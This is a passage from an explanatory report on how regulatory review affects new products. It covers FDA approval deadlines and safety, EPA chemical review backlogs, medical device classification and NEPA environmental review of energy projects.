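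The strongest challenge is *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli. They argue that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables, meaning factors that affect both the timing of approval and later safety problems. After they corrected the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, the FDA economist, and Lanthier had also signed the reply to the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

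The finding that approvals bunch near deadlines still stands, since Schick and colleagues contest only the safety result. The threefold increase in safety problems is not a reliable estimate, because it changes too much with the choice of data and controls. But a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is zero, and with only about two dozen problem drugs in the corrected 2008 data, even a real doubling of the risk would be easy to miss. Some increase in risk seems more likely than none, mainly because near-deadline drugs did worse than late ones, but nobody has measured its size well.

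Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of faster access may still have outweighed the harm. They also quote an advocate for AIDS patients, the group the deadlines were meant to help. The advocate regretted that activists and regulators had helped to release "drugs with well-documented toxicities" without rigorous evidence that they worked.

### December and the days before holidays

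Reviewers can also hurry to meet dates that no law sets. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for approvals bunched around such dates. They collected 3,312 American drug applications approved from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea.

In the combined data, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8.3% each month would get if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The December share was 15.1% in the United States and 21.1% elsewhere. U.S. regulators approved 46% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in the first or middle ten, and regulators in the other countries approved 51% more.

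Holidays help show whether the calendar is responsible. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. Official targets can't explain these patterns, since regulators' goals concern the time spent on each application. The FDA also reports its output by a financial year ending in September, so a rush to meet an annual total would show up that month.

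Cohen and colleagues think that officials try to finish pending work before a natural break. Consistent with this, regulators approved an especially large number of drugs in December in years when they had approved few before then.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved that year for the same disease, in both the American and the European data. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports, by a similar margin in the United States and a smaller one in Europe. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports. The American estimate for December is only borderline significant with the fullest controls, and the reports have the same weaknesses as those behind the Vioxx estimates.

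The evidence did not support two other explanations. Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year, but drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and allowing for market size and priority status did not remove the excess of adverse effects. Companies might also time risky applications to fall due in a busy month. Companies aiming for December would apply in February for a standard review or June for a priority one, but drugs submitted in those months had no more adverse effects than others.

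That second test also counts slightly against the desk-clearing theory, because if December made every review careless, drugs due in December should have turned out worse too. The results fit together better if the harm is concentrated in drugs due at other times that regulators hurried through or finally got around to in December.

To estimate the number of deaths, the authors made a short calculation:

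1. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time collects about 1,200 adverse-effect reports.
2. An excess of 20% therefore means about 18,500 extra reports a year.
3. About 7.6% of American reports concern a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year.
4. At $885,000 per life, a deliberately low figure, the loss is about $1.2 billion a year.

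Other assumptions raised the totals to 9,000 deaths and $8 billion. The calculation treats every extra report of a death as a death that a more careful review would have prevented, but a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. This could inflate the totals, though underreporting would lower them. The figures suggest only that the problem could be large. The study also could not measure what patients gained from the drugs. According to the study, if regulators are generally too strict, a laxer December might even do good, but that would be a reason to relax standards all year.

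They propose two remedies. One is a cap that would limit a regulator's drug approvals in any month to twice its monthly average over the previous eleven months. The other is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a year-end or holiday would get a last check early in the new period before going on sale.

By the study's figures, the cap would do little in the United States, where December approvals are about 1.95 times the average of the other months, just under the limit. In the other countries, they are about 2.9 times the average. The holding tank targets the problem more directly, but drugs that pass the second check would wait a few weeks.

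The calendar evidence is relevant to the earlier dispute because it covers thousands of approvals and uses dates unrelated to the user-fee law. It supports the view that hurried reviews let more harm through. A 20% excess in reports is much smaller than a tripling of severe problems, but the two measures are too different for one to replace the other.

### What the default does: new chemicals before and after 2016

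The two defaults can be compared under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which governs industrial chemicals, because Congress switched from silent to affirmative approval in 2016 but kept the 90-day window.

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that, in the 90 days it had under silent approval, the agency made a risk determination, a formal judgement of the danger, for about 20% of the chemicals submitted. The agency "dropped" the other 80% from further review and allowed them onto the market.

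An agency with limited staff can sensibly look quickly at everything and spend its time on the cases that seem most worrying, if the quick look is good at picking them out, so dropping a chemical was not necessarily neglect. But the burden of action fell on the EPA. If the office was busy or short of data, a chemical could reach the market without restrictions because nobody had built a case for them in time.

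The agency estimates that its workload grew about fivefold after 2016 because it went from handling a fifth of cases to all of them. It can extend the review window to 180 days.

When reviewers miss their deadlines, a queue forms. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical manufacturers' trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review in 2026. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had been waiting more than a year. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) also counts other kinds of submission and puts the backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January.

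The Council has an interest in showing that reviews are slow, and its snapshot overstates how long a typical chemical waits. Suppose ten easy cases and one hard case arrive each month, and an easy case takes one month to review while a hard one takes 24. At any time, 10 easy cases and 24 hard ones are pending, and 21 of those 34 have been waiting for more than three months. In a snapshot, 62% of pending cases would be late, even though the agency decides 91% of all cases within a month.

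The EPA also often gets companies' permission to take longer than 180 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. Companies may have little choice, since one that refuses risks a decision against it on incomplete evidence. Even with both corrections, 307 chemicals stuck for more than a year is a lot for a 90-day process.

The EPA has a shorter route, with a 30-day review period, for chemicals made in small amounts, usually no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. It has also developed a backlog, which according to Bloomberg Law happened as the agency stopped distinguishing these applications from full notices. A shorter deadline saves time only if reviewers also have less to do, and Richard Engler, a chemist at a consultancy and law firm that works on chemical regulation, points out that the core analysis is the same for both routes, because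 reviewers must examine the chemical's hazards and how people could be exposed to it.

The change in default therefore gave every chemical some scrutiny and shifted the burden of agency delays from the people exposed to chemicals to the companies that make them and their customers. The counts do not measure how much harm this prevented. Many of the chemicals that the EPA used to drop from review were probably safe, and delaying a new chemical does harm if it would have replaced a more dangerous one. Some of the queue comes from the workload rather than the default, because Congress required about five times as many decisions in the same 90 days.

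The contrast with drugs suggests that a strict default also needs some pressure on the reviewer. The FDA had fees at stake, and its reviews became much faster. The 90-day limit for chemicals has had no such effect, at least in recent years. But the pressure on the FDA also led it to bunch decisions near its deadlines, and may have reduced safety somewhat.

### Review in one to two months: the FDA's priority vouchers

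In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which the agency's then head, Marty Makary, launched to speed up review of selected drugs. A company with a voucher could expect a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

A drug qualified if it served at least one of five national priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative therapy, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving manufacturing to the United States, or being affordable. The company got rolling review and closer contact with FDA staff. Reviewers wrote their recommendations independently, and a council of senior officials from different fields then discussed them. The legal standard for approval did not change.

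Several experts doubted that reviewers could do the same work in that time. In PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, Harvard professor of medicine Aaron Kesselheim said that such a short review "does not have scientific precedent" and that the agency lacked the resources for it. PBS also reported that staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill had heard they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Richard Pazdur, briefly the FDA's top drug official, argued in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* that the right review time varies by application.

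Reviewers postponed decisions past the voucher deadline at least twice. In January 2026 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that reviewers had delayed a decision on Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks because of concerns about its trial data and its potential for abuse. They delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of adverse events, including a death. The voucher deadline was a promise by the commissioner, and missing it did not endanger the agency's fees.

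The choice of drugs caused as much trouble as the speed of review. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) found the five priorities poorly defined and the selection process opaque, and cited Makary's estimate that a voucher could be worth upwards of $100 million. Congress had not authorised the program, as a Democratic lawmaker complained in AP's *House lawmaker raises new concerns over FDA’s ultra-fast drug review program* (2026). Critics also asked whether companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices, were getting preference. A short review is valuable when competitors must wait ten months, and vague criteria make it easy to grant one as a favour.

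By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The approved drugs include a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss.

Twelve approvals are far too few to show whether the short reviews were safe. At the corrected 2008 rates, twelve ordinary approvals would lead to about 0.6 severe problems on average, and twelve rushed ones to about 1.8. Even at the higher rate, there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing none. The drugs were also not a random sample, since a new dose of a familiar medicine should be easier to review than a new compound.

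The voucher program may already be over. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. In November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the agency had shelved the program, though the health department says it is continuing. McGovern says the council did not vet the two most recent approvals. One of them was for daraxonrasib, a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer, where delay is especially harmful. It took about as long to approve as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do under the FDA's existing fast procedures, which don't require a voucher.

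Nine drugs remain in the program, and career scientists have taken back control of their review timelines. McGovern suggests that hospitals planning to buy these drugs revisit the launch dates they expected.

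## Do reviews hold back first-of-a-kind products most?

Reviewers can judge a new dose of a familiar medicine fairly quickly because they already know which tests matter. The first product of its kind has no such precedent. The firm must guess what evidence the agency will accept, and the agency must work out how to judge the product during the review. Later firms can see which evidence succeeded and produce the same kind, so they benefit from knowledge that the first firm paid for.

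A regulator also has a reason to review pioneers faster, since some patients may have no other treatment. So a pioneer could wait more or less time than the products that follow it, and the pattern differs between drugs and devices.

### Why the first medical device waits longer

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, that companies submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 FDA product codes, each covering devices with the same design and function. Stern ranked the devices in each code by submission date and compared their review times, adjusting for the firm, its past approvals, the year and whether the FDA gave the device priority.

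The first device in a product code spent 7.2 months, or about 34%, longer in review than the second. The pattern was reversed for drugs. Review of the first drug for a disease took 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs, and review time rose by about 2% with each later drug.

This is probably because drug review has a long-established template. Companies normally test a drug in three phases of randomised trials and submit the results in well-defined sections. Devices vary far more, and the rules allow many kinds of study, so a company may finish a trial and then learn that the FDA wanted a different one. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed the FDA was close to approving its device for shrinking enlarged hearts, but the agency recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

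Stern tested whether the delay came from unfamiliar technology or from unclear requirements. In 1984, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electric pulses. Some later models received new product codes because of design changes, such as a second electrode. Reviewers already understood the technology by then, but the first device in each new code still waited longer. Across the data, once Stern accounted for whether a device's product code was new, the newness of its technology explained no more of the delay.

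Unclear requirements mattered much more. For nine types of device, the FDA had already approved several of each before it published guidance on what an application should contain. Later applicants got approval about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner. Some of that gain may have come from reviewers' growing experience rather than the guidance. Guidance also usually comes too late to help the first applicant. Companies had submitted five drug-coated stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) before the FDA published its criteria in 2008. According to the Smith School of Business, Stern recommends that firms help the FDA write standards early in development, before anyone applies.

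Stern also examined votes at 110 meetings of the FDA's expert advisory committees. Members with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely than others to support a new device, but no more likely to support a new drug. The extra support went to products from competitors of the companies they had ties to. That would make sense if one company's approval makes it easier for its rivals to get later devices approved, although a simple comparison of votes can't establish the members' motives.

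The extra wait uses up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer device can expect to sell without competition. It also shortens the time the device can sell under patent, because patents run from the filing date. In Europe, drug makers can recover some of that time but device makers cannot. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's rules, describes a 2026 economic model in which a three-year extension for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at Europe by about 13%. This estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

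Stern measured only the months between application and approval, and only for devices that were approved. If pioneers also run longer trials before they apply, or give up more often, their disadvantage is larger than Stern's estimate.

### Do shorter reviews bring out radical products?

Delay may not deter first-of-a-kind products the most, even if they wait longest for review. In *The impact of regulatory review time on incremental and radical innovation*, Onur and Söderberg (2020) used all FDA approvals of high-risk devices from 1978 to 2007 to compare incremental and radical products. Their model predicted that shorter reviews would draw firms into new device markets, and that firms would shift research toward whichever kind of application had the shorter review. The data generally supported these predictions, but firms responded more strongly to review times for incremental products than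 for radical ones.

If that is right, shortening every review by a month would add more improved versions of existing devices than first-of-a-kind devices. Radical projects may depend more on whether the science is ready, which Peltzman's estimate of the fall in new drugs leaves out. They may also promise enough profit to justify a few extra months of review. However, patients could still lose more from one abandoned first-of-a-kind device than from several abandoned improvements.

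### Full approval or clearance by similarity

American device law also treats novelty as a reason for heavier review. As *Ensuring patient safety and benefit in use of medical devices* explains, a 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, generally only have to register their facilities. Most Class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

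In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, clearance cost $24 million on average and premarket approval cost $75 million. The companies reported these figures themselves and had some reason to exaggerate. The FDA puts a markedly new device in Class III, which usually requires premarket approval, because nobody yet knows its risks. Since 1997, a company has been able to petition for a lower class. A company with a modified version of an old device can often use clearance instead.

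This gives companies a reason to stay close to old designs. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post by an advocate of lighter regulation, argues that manufacturers often avoid the latest technology because it could threaten their claim of similarity, and that this makes devices less safe and more expensive. The argument is plausible, but companies can still improve devices considerably under the similarity rule, as they did when the FDA moved some device types out of full approval.

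### What happened when devices moved to lighter review

In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from full approval to clearance, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and 56 lower-risk types that it moved from clearance to registration only, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers compared each type with similar devices whose class did not change and found no sign that the two groups' trends had differed before the changes.

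| Outcome | Full approval to clearance | Clearance to registration only |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | More than doubled | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | Up about 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The 600% increase starts from one new firm every ten years for each device type, so it means less than one new firm a year. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of Rogers's results, Fiedler notes that new devices also started from a low base, rising by about 2.3 a year from 0.5. These are still large changes for small markets. Later patents on the reclassified devices also received two to three times as many citations, and many covered better coatings and less invasive ways to insert a device. The estimated fall in prices is less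 certain, because Rogers used an AI model to match devices to medical procedures, and the fall was only about 13% when human coders did the matching.

Safety improved even though removing a check would normally let more harm through. Rogers attributes this to legal liability. In the 1990s, clearance protected many companies from injury lawsuits, and they lost that protection for devices that needed only registration. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, increased their safety-related patents most. A later group of devices had no such protection to lose when the FDA deregulated them in 2015, and their safety record did not change. Both patterns fit the liability explanation. The safety data come from reports of harm to the FDA, which can miss many injuries, but a change in reporting alone would not easily explain why the 2015 group was different.

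The results for devices moved out of full approval are less reassuring. Rogers's preferred comparison suggests more hospitalisations, but the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no change. Fiedler called these safety results mixed and noisy.

The age of a device type also mattered. Rogers estimated that moving a type from full approval to clearance tends to increase the share of reports involving serious harm if the type has been in use for less than about 30 years, and to reduce it after that. For the move to registration only, the turning point was about 63 years. These thresholds are rough because they come from a small number of device types. Still, they give a reason to review first-of-a-kind devices more closely, since testing before sale reveals the most when little is known about how a device will fail.

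None of this tests lighter review for a first-of-a-kind device. The FDA chose established types that it already thought were relatively safe. The evidence in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* that extra testing helps buyers concerns high-risk cardiovascular devices.

### What consumers lost while telephone services waited

Telecommunications regulators have held back entire new services for years. Prieger compared services in Indiana under two sets of rules in *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*. Under the older rules, the state limited the telephone company's profit to a set return on its investment. After the state relaxed those rules, the company created services at three times the old rate, and the expected approval delay nearly disappeared. Prieger's model predicts that consumers would have received 12 times as many services if the looser rules had applied throughout.

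Pre-approval was probably not the only cause of the difference. A company that can keep more of its profit has a stronger reason to invent services, even if the approval process stays the same. Counting services also gives a minor calling feature the same weight as a major new product.

Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, tried to estimate the monetary cost of the delays to voicemail and mobile phones. This is difficult because a product that isn't on sale has no price or customers. Hausman's method has four steps.

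1. Treat the missing product as if it were on sale at a price so high that nobody buys it. The lowest such price is the "virtual price".
2. Once the product goes on sale, use differences in price between places to estimate how strongly customers respond to price.
3. Extend that relationship upward to find the price at which sales would fall to zero.
4. Add up the difference between what each customer would have paid and what they did pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this is ½ × quantity × (virtual price − actual price).

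The same approach works for ordinary goods. According to NBER's *New Products and Price Indices*, Hausman estimated that the virtual price of Apple Cinnamon Cheerios was about twice its actual price.

For voicemail, Hausman used data from 18 states between 1991 and 1994 and found that a 10% higher price meant about 16% fewer subscribers. The average price was about $8 a month, which gives a virtual price of about $13 if the demand curve is a straight line. With 16 million subscribers, the annual benefit is then ½ × 16 million × $5 × 12 months, or $480 million. His main estimate is $1.27 billion, because he thought some customers would have paid far more than a straight line implies.

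By this method, a ban costs consumers much more than a high price does. Hausman estimated that a 50% higher price for voicemail would have cost consumers about $170 million a year, whereas keeping it off the market cost them its whole benefit.

In 1981, AT&T asked for permission to offer voicemail. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to let the company build it into the ordinary telephone network, fearing that telephone customers would subsidise it. The court judgment that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering such services until 1988. Hausman estimates that these restrictions delayed voicemail by five to seven years.

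Mobile phones were delayed longer. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983, after Scandinavia and Japan had started using equipment invented at AT&T. Hausman estimated that the service was worth $24 billion to $50 billion a year and that the delay cost close to $100 billion in total. An earlier study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated the loss at about $85 billion.

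Hausman prefers $31 billion as the lower end of the annual range, but that figure appears to rest on an error. He gives the virtual price as $97 a month and argues that $125 is more realistic. But with 42 million subscribers paying about $49, a virtual price of $97 would produce a benefit of only $12 billion. His estimate of how customers respond to price implies a virtual price of about $145, which does produce $24 billion. The $24 billion figure therefore already assumes a virtual price above $125.

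The cost of the delay is even more uncertain. For 1983, Hausman assumed as many subscribers as in 1994 at a price 50% higher, which gives a loss of $33.5 billion. Halving the assumed demand cuts the loss to $16.7 billion. Mobile phones in the 1970s would have been expensive and bulky, so losses in the first years were probably smaller. Hausman had also testified for local telephone companies in an FCC case. But even a quarter of his total would be a very large loss.

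Neither delay involved checking whether a product would injure anyone. For mobile phones, the FCC spent years deciding whether AT&T, its rivals or both should run the service. The $100 billion is therefore the cost of indecision about competition and shouldn't be used as the cost of a safety test. But the case shows how badly people can underestimate the value of a first-of-a-kind product. Around the time of its breakup, AT&T predicted about 1 million mobile subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Even a careful agency using that forecast would have underestimated the cost of delay.

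### Does early contact with reviewers help?

Stern proposed settling the evidence requirements for devices before a firm applies. The FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012, does something similar for drugs. NBER's *Speeding the Development and Approval of Breakthrough Drugs* explains that, to qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition and meet an unmet need, and the company must provide substantial early evidence of a major advance over existing treatments. Companies apply after the first or second phase of human trials. The FDA then gives them more feedback while they plan and run the remaining trials.

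*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared similar types of drugs before and after the FDA's breakthrough therapy programme began. Designation shortened clinical development by 23% and made trials simpler, with no detectable change in safety after approval. For a drug that would otherwise spend five years in clinical development, that saves about 14 months, more than the FDA's user-fee deadlines could have saved from a ten-month review. *FDA breakthrough therapy designation reduced late-stage drug development time* (2024) compared designated drugs with similar drugs identified by FDA experts and also found that designation shortened the path to approval.

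Some of the time saved could reflect the drugs themselves. A drug with striking early results may need a smaller trial whatever the agency does, and comparing broadly similar drugs can't fully remove that advantage. Serious side effects are also rare enough that a modest increase would be hard to detect. Still, the result is more encouraging than the evidence on drugs approved near a deadline, because most of the time is saved before the application arrives, so reviewers don't have to do the same work in fewer weeks. They do have to spend more time advising companies, and an agency with too few staff may have to take that time from other products.

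### Small firms and established firms

Waiting for review costs more for a firm that has to borrow or raise money from investors to get through it. In Stern's model, a firm goes first only if the profit it expects from being first exceeds that cost, so firms with little cash should go first less often. She tested this on the makers of 241 cardiovascular devices. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how she defined "constrained". Firms with little money may also lack the skills or scientific staff to go first, so review delay may not explain the whole gap.

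Lack of experience with the regulator is a separate handicap. When devices moved from full approval to clearance, Rogers found that submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50% among the most experienced. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the inexperienced firms had submitted very few devices before. Firm size and experience were unrelated in his data, so the difference is not simply due to large firms knowing the rules better. The breakthrough designation also had the most effect on less experienced firms, perhaps because established companies already know what reviewers want.

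The newcomers were mostly new businesses. Rogers looked up 20 companies that began submitting spinal implants after the FDA relaxed its rules for these devices in 2008, and only one was a subsidiary of an existing firm. Heavy review can also push small firms toward other routes. A start-up chief executive quoted in *Stuck in translation* said peers had recommended avoiding the most regulated pathways.

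After devices moved to registration only, safety improved less among small firms than among large ones, and a growing share of injury claims against small firms ended in bankruptcy. A company that can't pay damages has less to fear from a lawsuit. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the firms' products. Lighter review could then let small firms enter the market without leaving injured patients to bear the cost.

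## Has environmental review delayed new infrastructure and energy technology?

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), the main environmental review law in the United States, requires a federal agency to study and publish a project's environmental effects before approving or funding it. Drug and device regulators can refuse a product, but NEPA allows an agency to approve a project even if the study finds it harmful. Other laws generally govern the permit itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. NEPA therefore affects adoption mainly through delay and through any changes the agency, the developer or the public makes in response to the findings.

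### Three levels of review

An agency first decides how much study a project needs. Zapatka and Landau (2026) describe three levels in *NEPA by the Numbers*, a study for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon energy.

- A **categorical exclusion** covers types of action that normally do no significant harm. It takes days or weeks.
- An **environmental assessment** is a shorter study, for projects whose effects are probably minor or unknown. If it finds significant effects, the agency moves on to a full statement.
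- An **environmental impact statement** is the full study. The agency publishes a notice of intent, asks the public what to examine, issues a draft, takes comments, publishes a final statement and then issues its decision.

Zapatka and Landau analysed roughly 32,000 energy reviews, of which 91% were exclusions. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, estimates that about 99% of all federal environmental reviews take one of the two lighter forms. GAO (2014), Congress's auditor, found that agencies do not routinely count their lighter reviews, so CEQ's estimate relies on a count of economic stimulus projects from 2011 and on transport data.

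These percentages are a poor guide to large projects, because many exclusions cover research grants and office tasks, while a single impact statement may concern a power line hundreds of miles long. Many projects also never trigger NEPA. About 95% of American solar capacity is on private land, where there is usually no federal decision to review. Zapatka and Landau also cite research by David Adelman, who found that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full impact statement. NEPA therefore can't explain much of the wait for an ordinary solar farm. It matters far more for offshore wind, long power lines and anything on federal land, including much of the country's geothermal resource.

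### How long a full statement takes

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements, timed from the notice of intent to the final statement.

| Year of final statement | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time (years) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

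The mean length of a review is much higher than the median because a few reviews last more than a decade, so the mean overstates how long a typical review takes. For 2021 to 2024, the median time from notice to final decision was 2.5 years, while the mean was 3.8 years.

Even the median combines several kinds of delay. If a developer runs out of money for a year, or spends a year redesigning its project, that year counts as review time. CEQ did not subtract such pauses because agencies have not consistently recorded them. The figures also exclude work done before the notice of intent.

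### One project from lease to power

Vineyard Wind 1, off Massachusetts, was the first large offshore wind farm to receive US federal approval. Its dates make it possible to separate the causes of delay that the official figures combine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Federal auction of the seabed lease |
| December 2017 | Developer files its construction plan |
| March 2018 | Notice of intent |
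| December 2018 | Draft statement |
| August 2019 | Government widens the study to cover other planned wind farms |
| June 2020 | Supplementary draft |
| December 2020 | Developer withdraws its plan to check the design for larger turbines |
| March 2021 | Final statement, after the developer resubmits |
| May 2021 | Approval |
| November 2021 | Construction begins |
| January 2024 | First power reaches the grid |

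The review took about 38 months, roughly half of the six years between the plan and the first power. About 21 of those months came after the summer of 2019, when the developer had expected a decision. Most of that delay came from the government's decision to widen the study, and about two months came from the developer's own withdrawal.

Before the review, almost three years passed between the lease auction and the construction plan, while the developer surveyed the site and designed the project. Opponents sued after the approval, but construction continued while the courts considered and rejected their claims.

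### Lawsuits and the queue for the grid

Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports figures from Resources for the Future, a research institute, on solar and wind projects that completed full environmental impact statements. Opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects in court. Challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the rest.

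Lawsuits probably did not cause the whole 15-month gap. Opponents sue over the projects they dislike most, which tend to be large or in sensitive places, and those projects would often have been slow anyway. Lawsuits over full statements also affect few wind and solar projects. If fewer than 5% of these projects need a full statement, and between a third and a half of those end up in court, about 2% of the total face such a lawsuit.

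The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, yet Joule Post reports an average delay of 3.9 years. That figure is the time from the review's publication to the end of the appeal, and a developer may build during some of it, as Vineyard Wind did. The sample also includes only disputes that went to appeal, which last longest.

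The cost of a lawsuit depends on how much the developer has already spent. Joule Post assumes that the full $845 million cost of a 500-megawatt solar plant sits idle for 15 months. At 8% annual interest, that would cost about $85 million. But developers rarely spend the full construction budget while a court might still cancel the permit. If the developer had spent 5% of the budget, the interest would be about $4 million. The larger loss would then be the delayed electricity and the projects that investors never fund because a court might stop them.

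Grid connection can delay a project as much as NEPA does. The median American power project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to operating, and in PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic states, the process took more than eight years. Some of this time overlaps with environmental review, so the two delays can't simply be added. An environmental permit in 2027 won't help a project operate sooner if it can't connect to the grid until 2030.

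Power lines are harder, because one line may need federal approval and permission from every state it crosses. The developer of SunZia, which runs about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and received it in January 2015. New Mexico's utility commission turned the project down in 2018. The developer then changed part of the route, which required a second impact statement, and began building in September 2023 after a second federal approval. The first federal review took more than six years. Another eight years passed before construction began, and state permits and the new route caused much of that delay.

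### Geothermal wells and oil wells

Geothermal developers drill into hot rock to make electricity, using rigs much like those of oil companies, but American law has treated the two kinds of well differently for two decades. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 created exclusions from environmental assessment for certain oil and gas drilling on federal land, including at sites drilled within the previous five years. Congress created no equivalent for geothermal wells, so a similar well in similar ground could require an assessment.

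The difference adds up because geothermal drilling comes in stages. A developer drills test wells to find out whether the rock is hot and permeable enough, and only then plans the main wells and the power plant. Each stage can trigger its own review. Zapatka and Landau put the median assessment for low-carbon energy at ten months. Three assessments in a row would take about 30 months, whereas three exclusions would take a few weeks each. The wait comes early, when the developer has not yet proved the resource and investors are least willing to pay for it. (The ten-month figure is approximate, since software extracted the dates from the documents, and another part of the same study gives 421 days for a standard assessment.)

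Oil and gas drilling gained new exclusions from detailed NEPA review in 2005 and then boomed, while geothermal, which did not gain them, barely grew. It is hard to tell how much the exclusions contributed to this difference. Much of the oil and gas boom took place on private land, where NEPA seldom applies, and new drilling methods and high prices drove it. Even on federal land, a 2009 GAO audit found that officials had used the exclusions for about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling permits over three years, or 28%, so most permits still went through some other form of review. Geothermal developers also face a high risk of drilling a dry well, and they had no shale boom to bring down their costs.

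So the unequal rules probably slowed geothermal exploration, but nobody has a good estimate of how many plants went unbuilt as a result. The same audit found that field offices had often misused exclusions by applying them to wells that did not qualify.

The gap has since narrowed. The Interior Department began adopting exclusions for geothermal exploration in 2024, and Congress went further in December 2026 with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The law's exclusions include geothermal tests, some gas pipeline work and infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million, according to *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the law, writes in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) that geothermal had faced "disparate regulatory burdens".

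### What the reviews achieve

Vineyard Wind's design changed during its review. The developer had proposed up to 100 turbines, and the government approved no more than 84. It also ruled out six sites at the northern end of the project, partly to protect the view from shore, and required a nautical mile between turbines, which helps fishing boats and rescue crews.

It is unclear how much NEPA contributed to these changes. Fishermen and the Coast Guard had pressed for wider spacing, and developers in the area had agreed to it before the review ended. The project eventually used only 62 turbines, mainly because larger models became available during the wait. Environmental review also does not check for every danger. In July 2024 one of the blades broke and scattered debris in the sea, and the manufacturer blamed faulty bonding at its factory.

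The best documented benefit of environmental review is the public's influence on decisions. Stava and colleagues (2025) found that public comments on federal environmental decisions often led agencies to change what they approved. Some of the influence comes outside the formal process, during months that developers would call a delay. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer, argues in a memo on the new law, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, that reviews give environmental groups time to organise and inform the public.

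Projects that developers drop are much harder to count. CEQ leaves withdrawn and cancelled statements out of its timing data. A developer may also give up because of the findings, the wait or a fall in electricity prices. Nobody records designs that developers rejected before review because they would have looked bad in a public document. Studies of the FDA have the same problem with drugs that were never submitted, but environmental review also lacks good records of the projects that were submitted.

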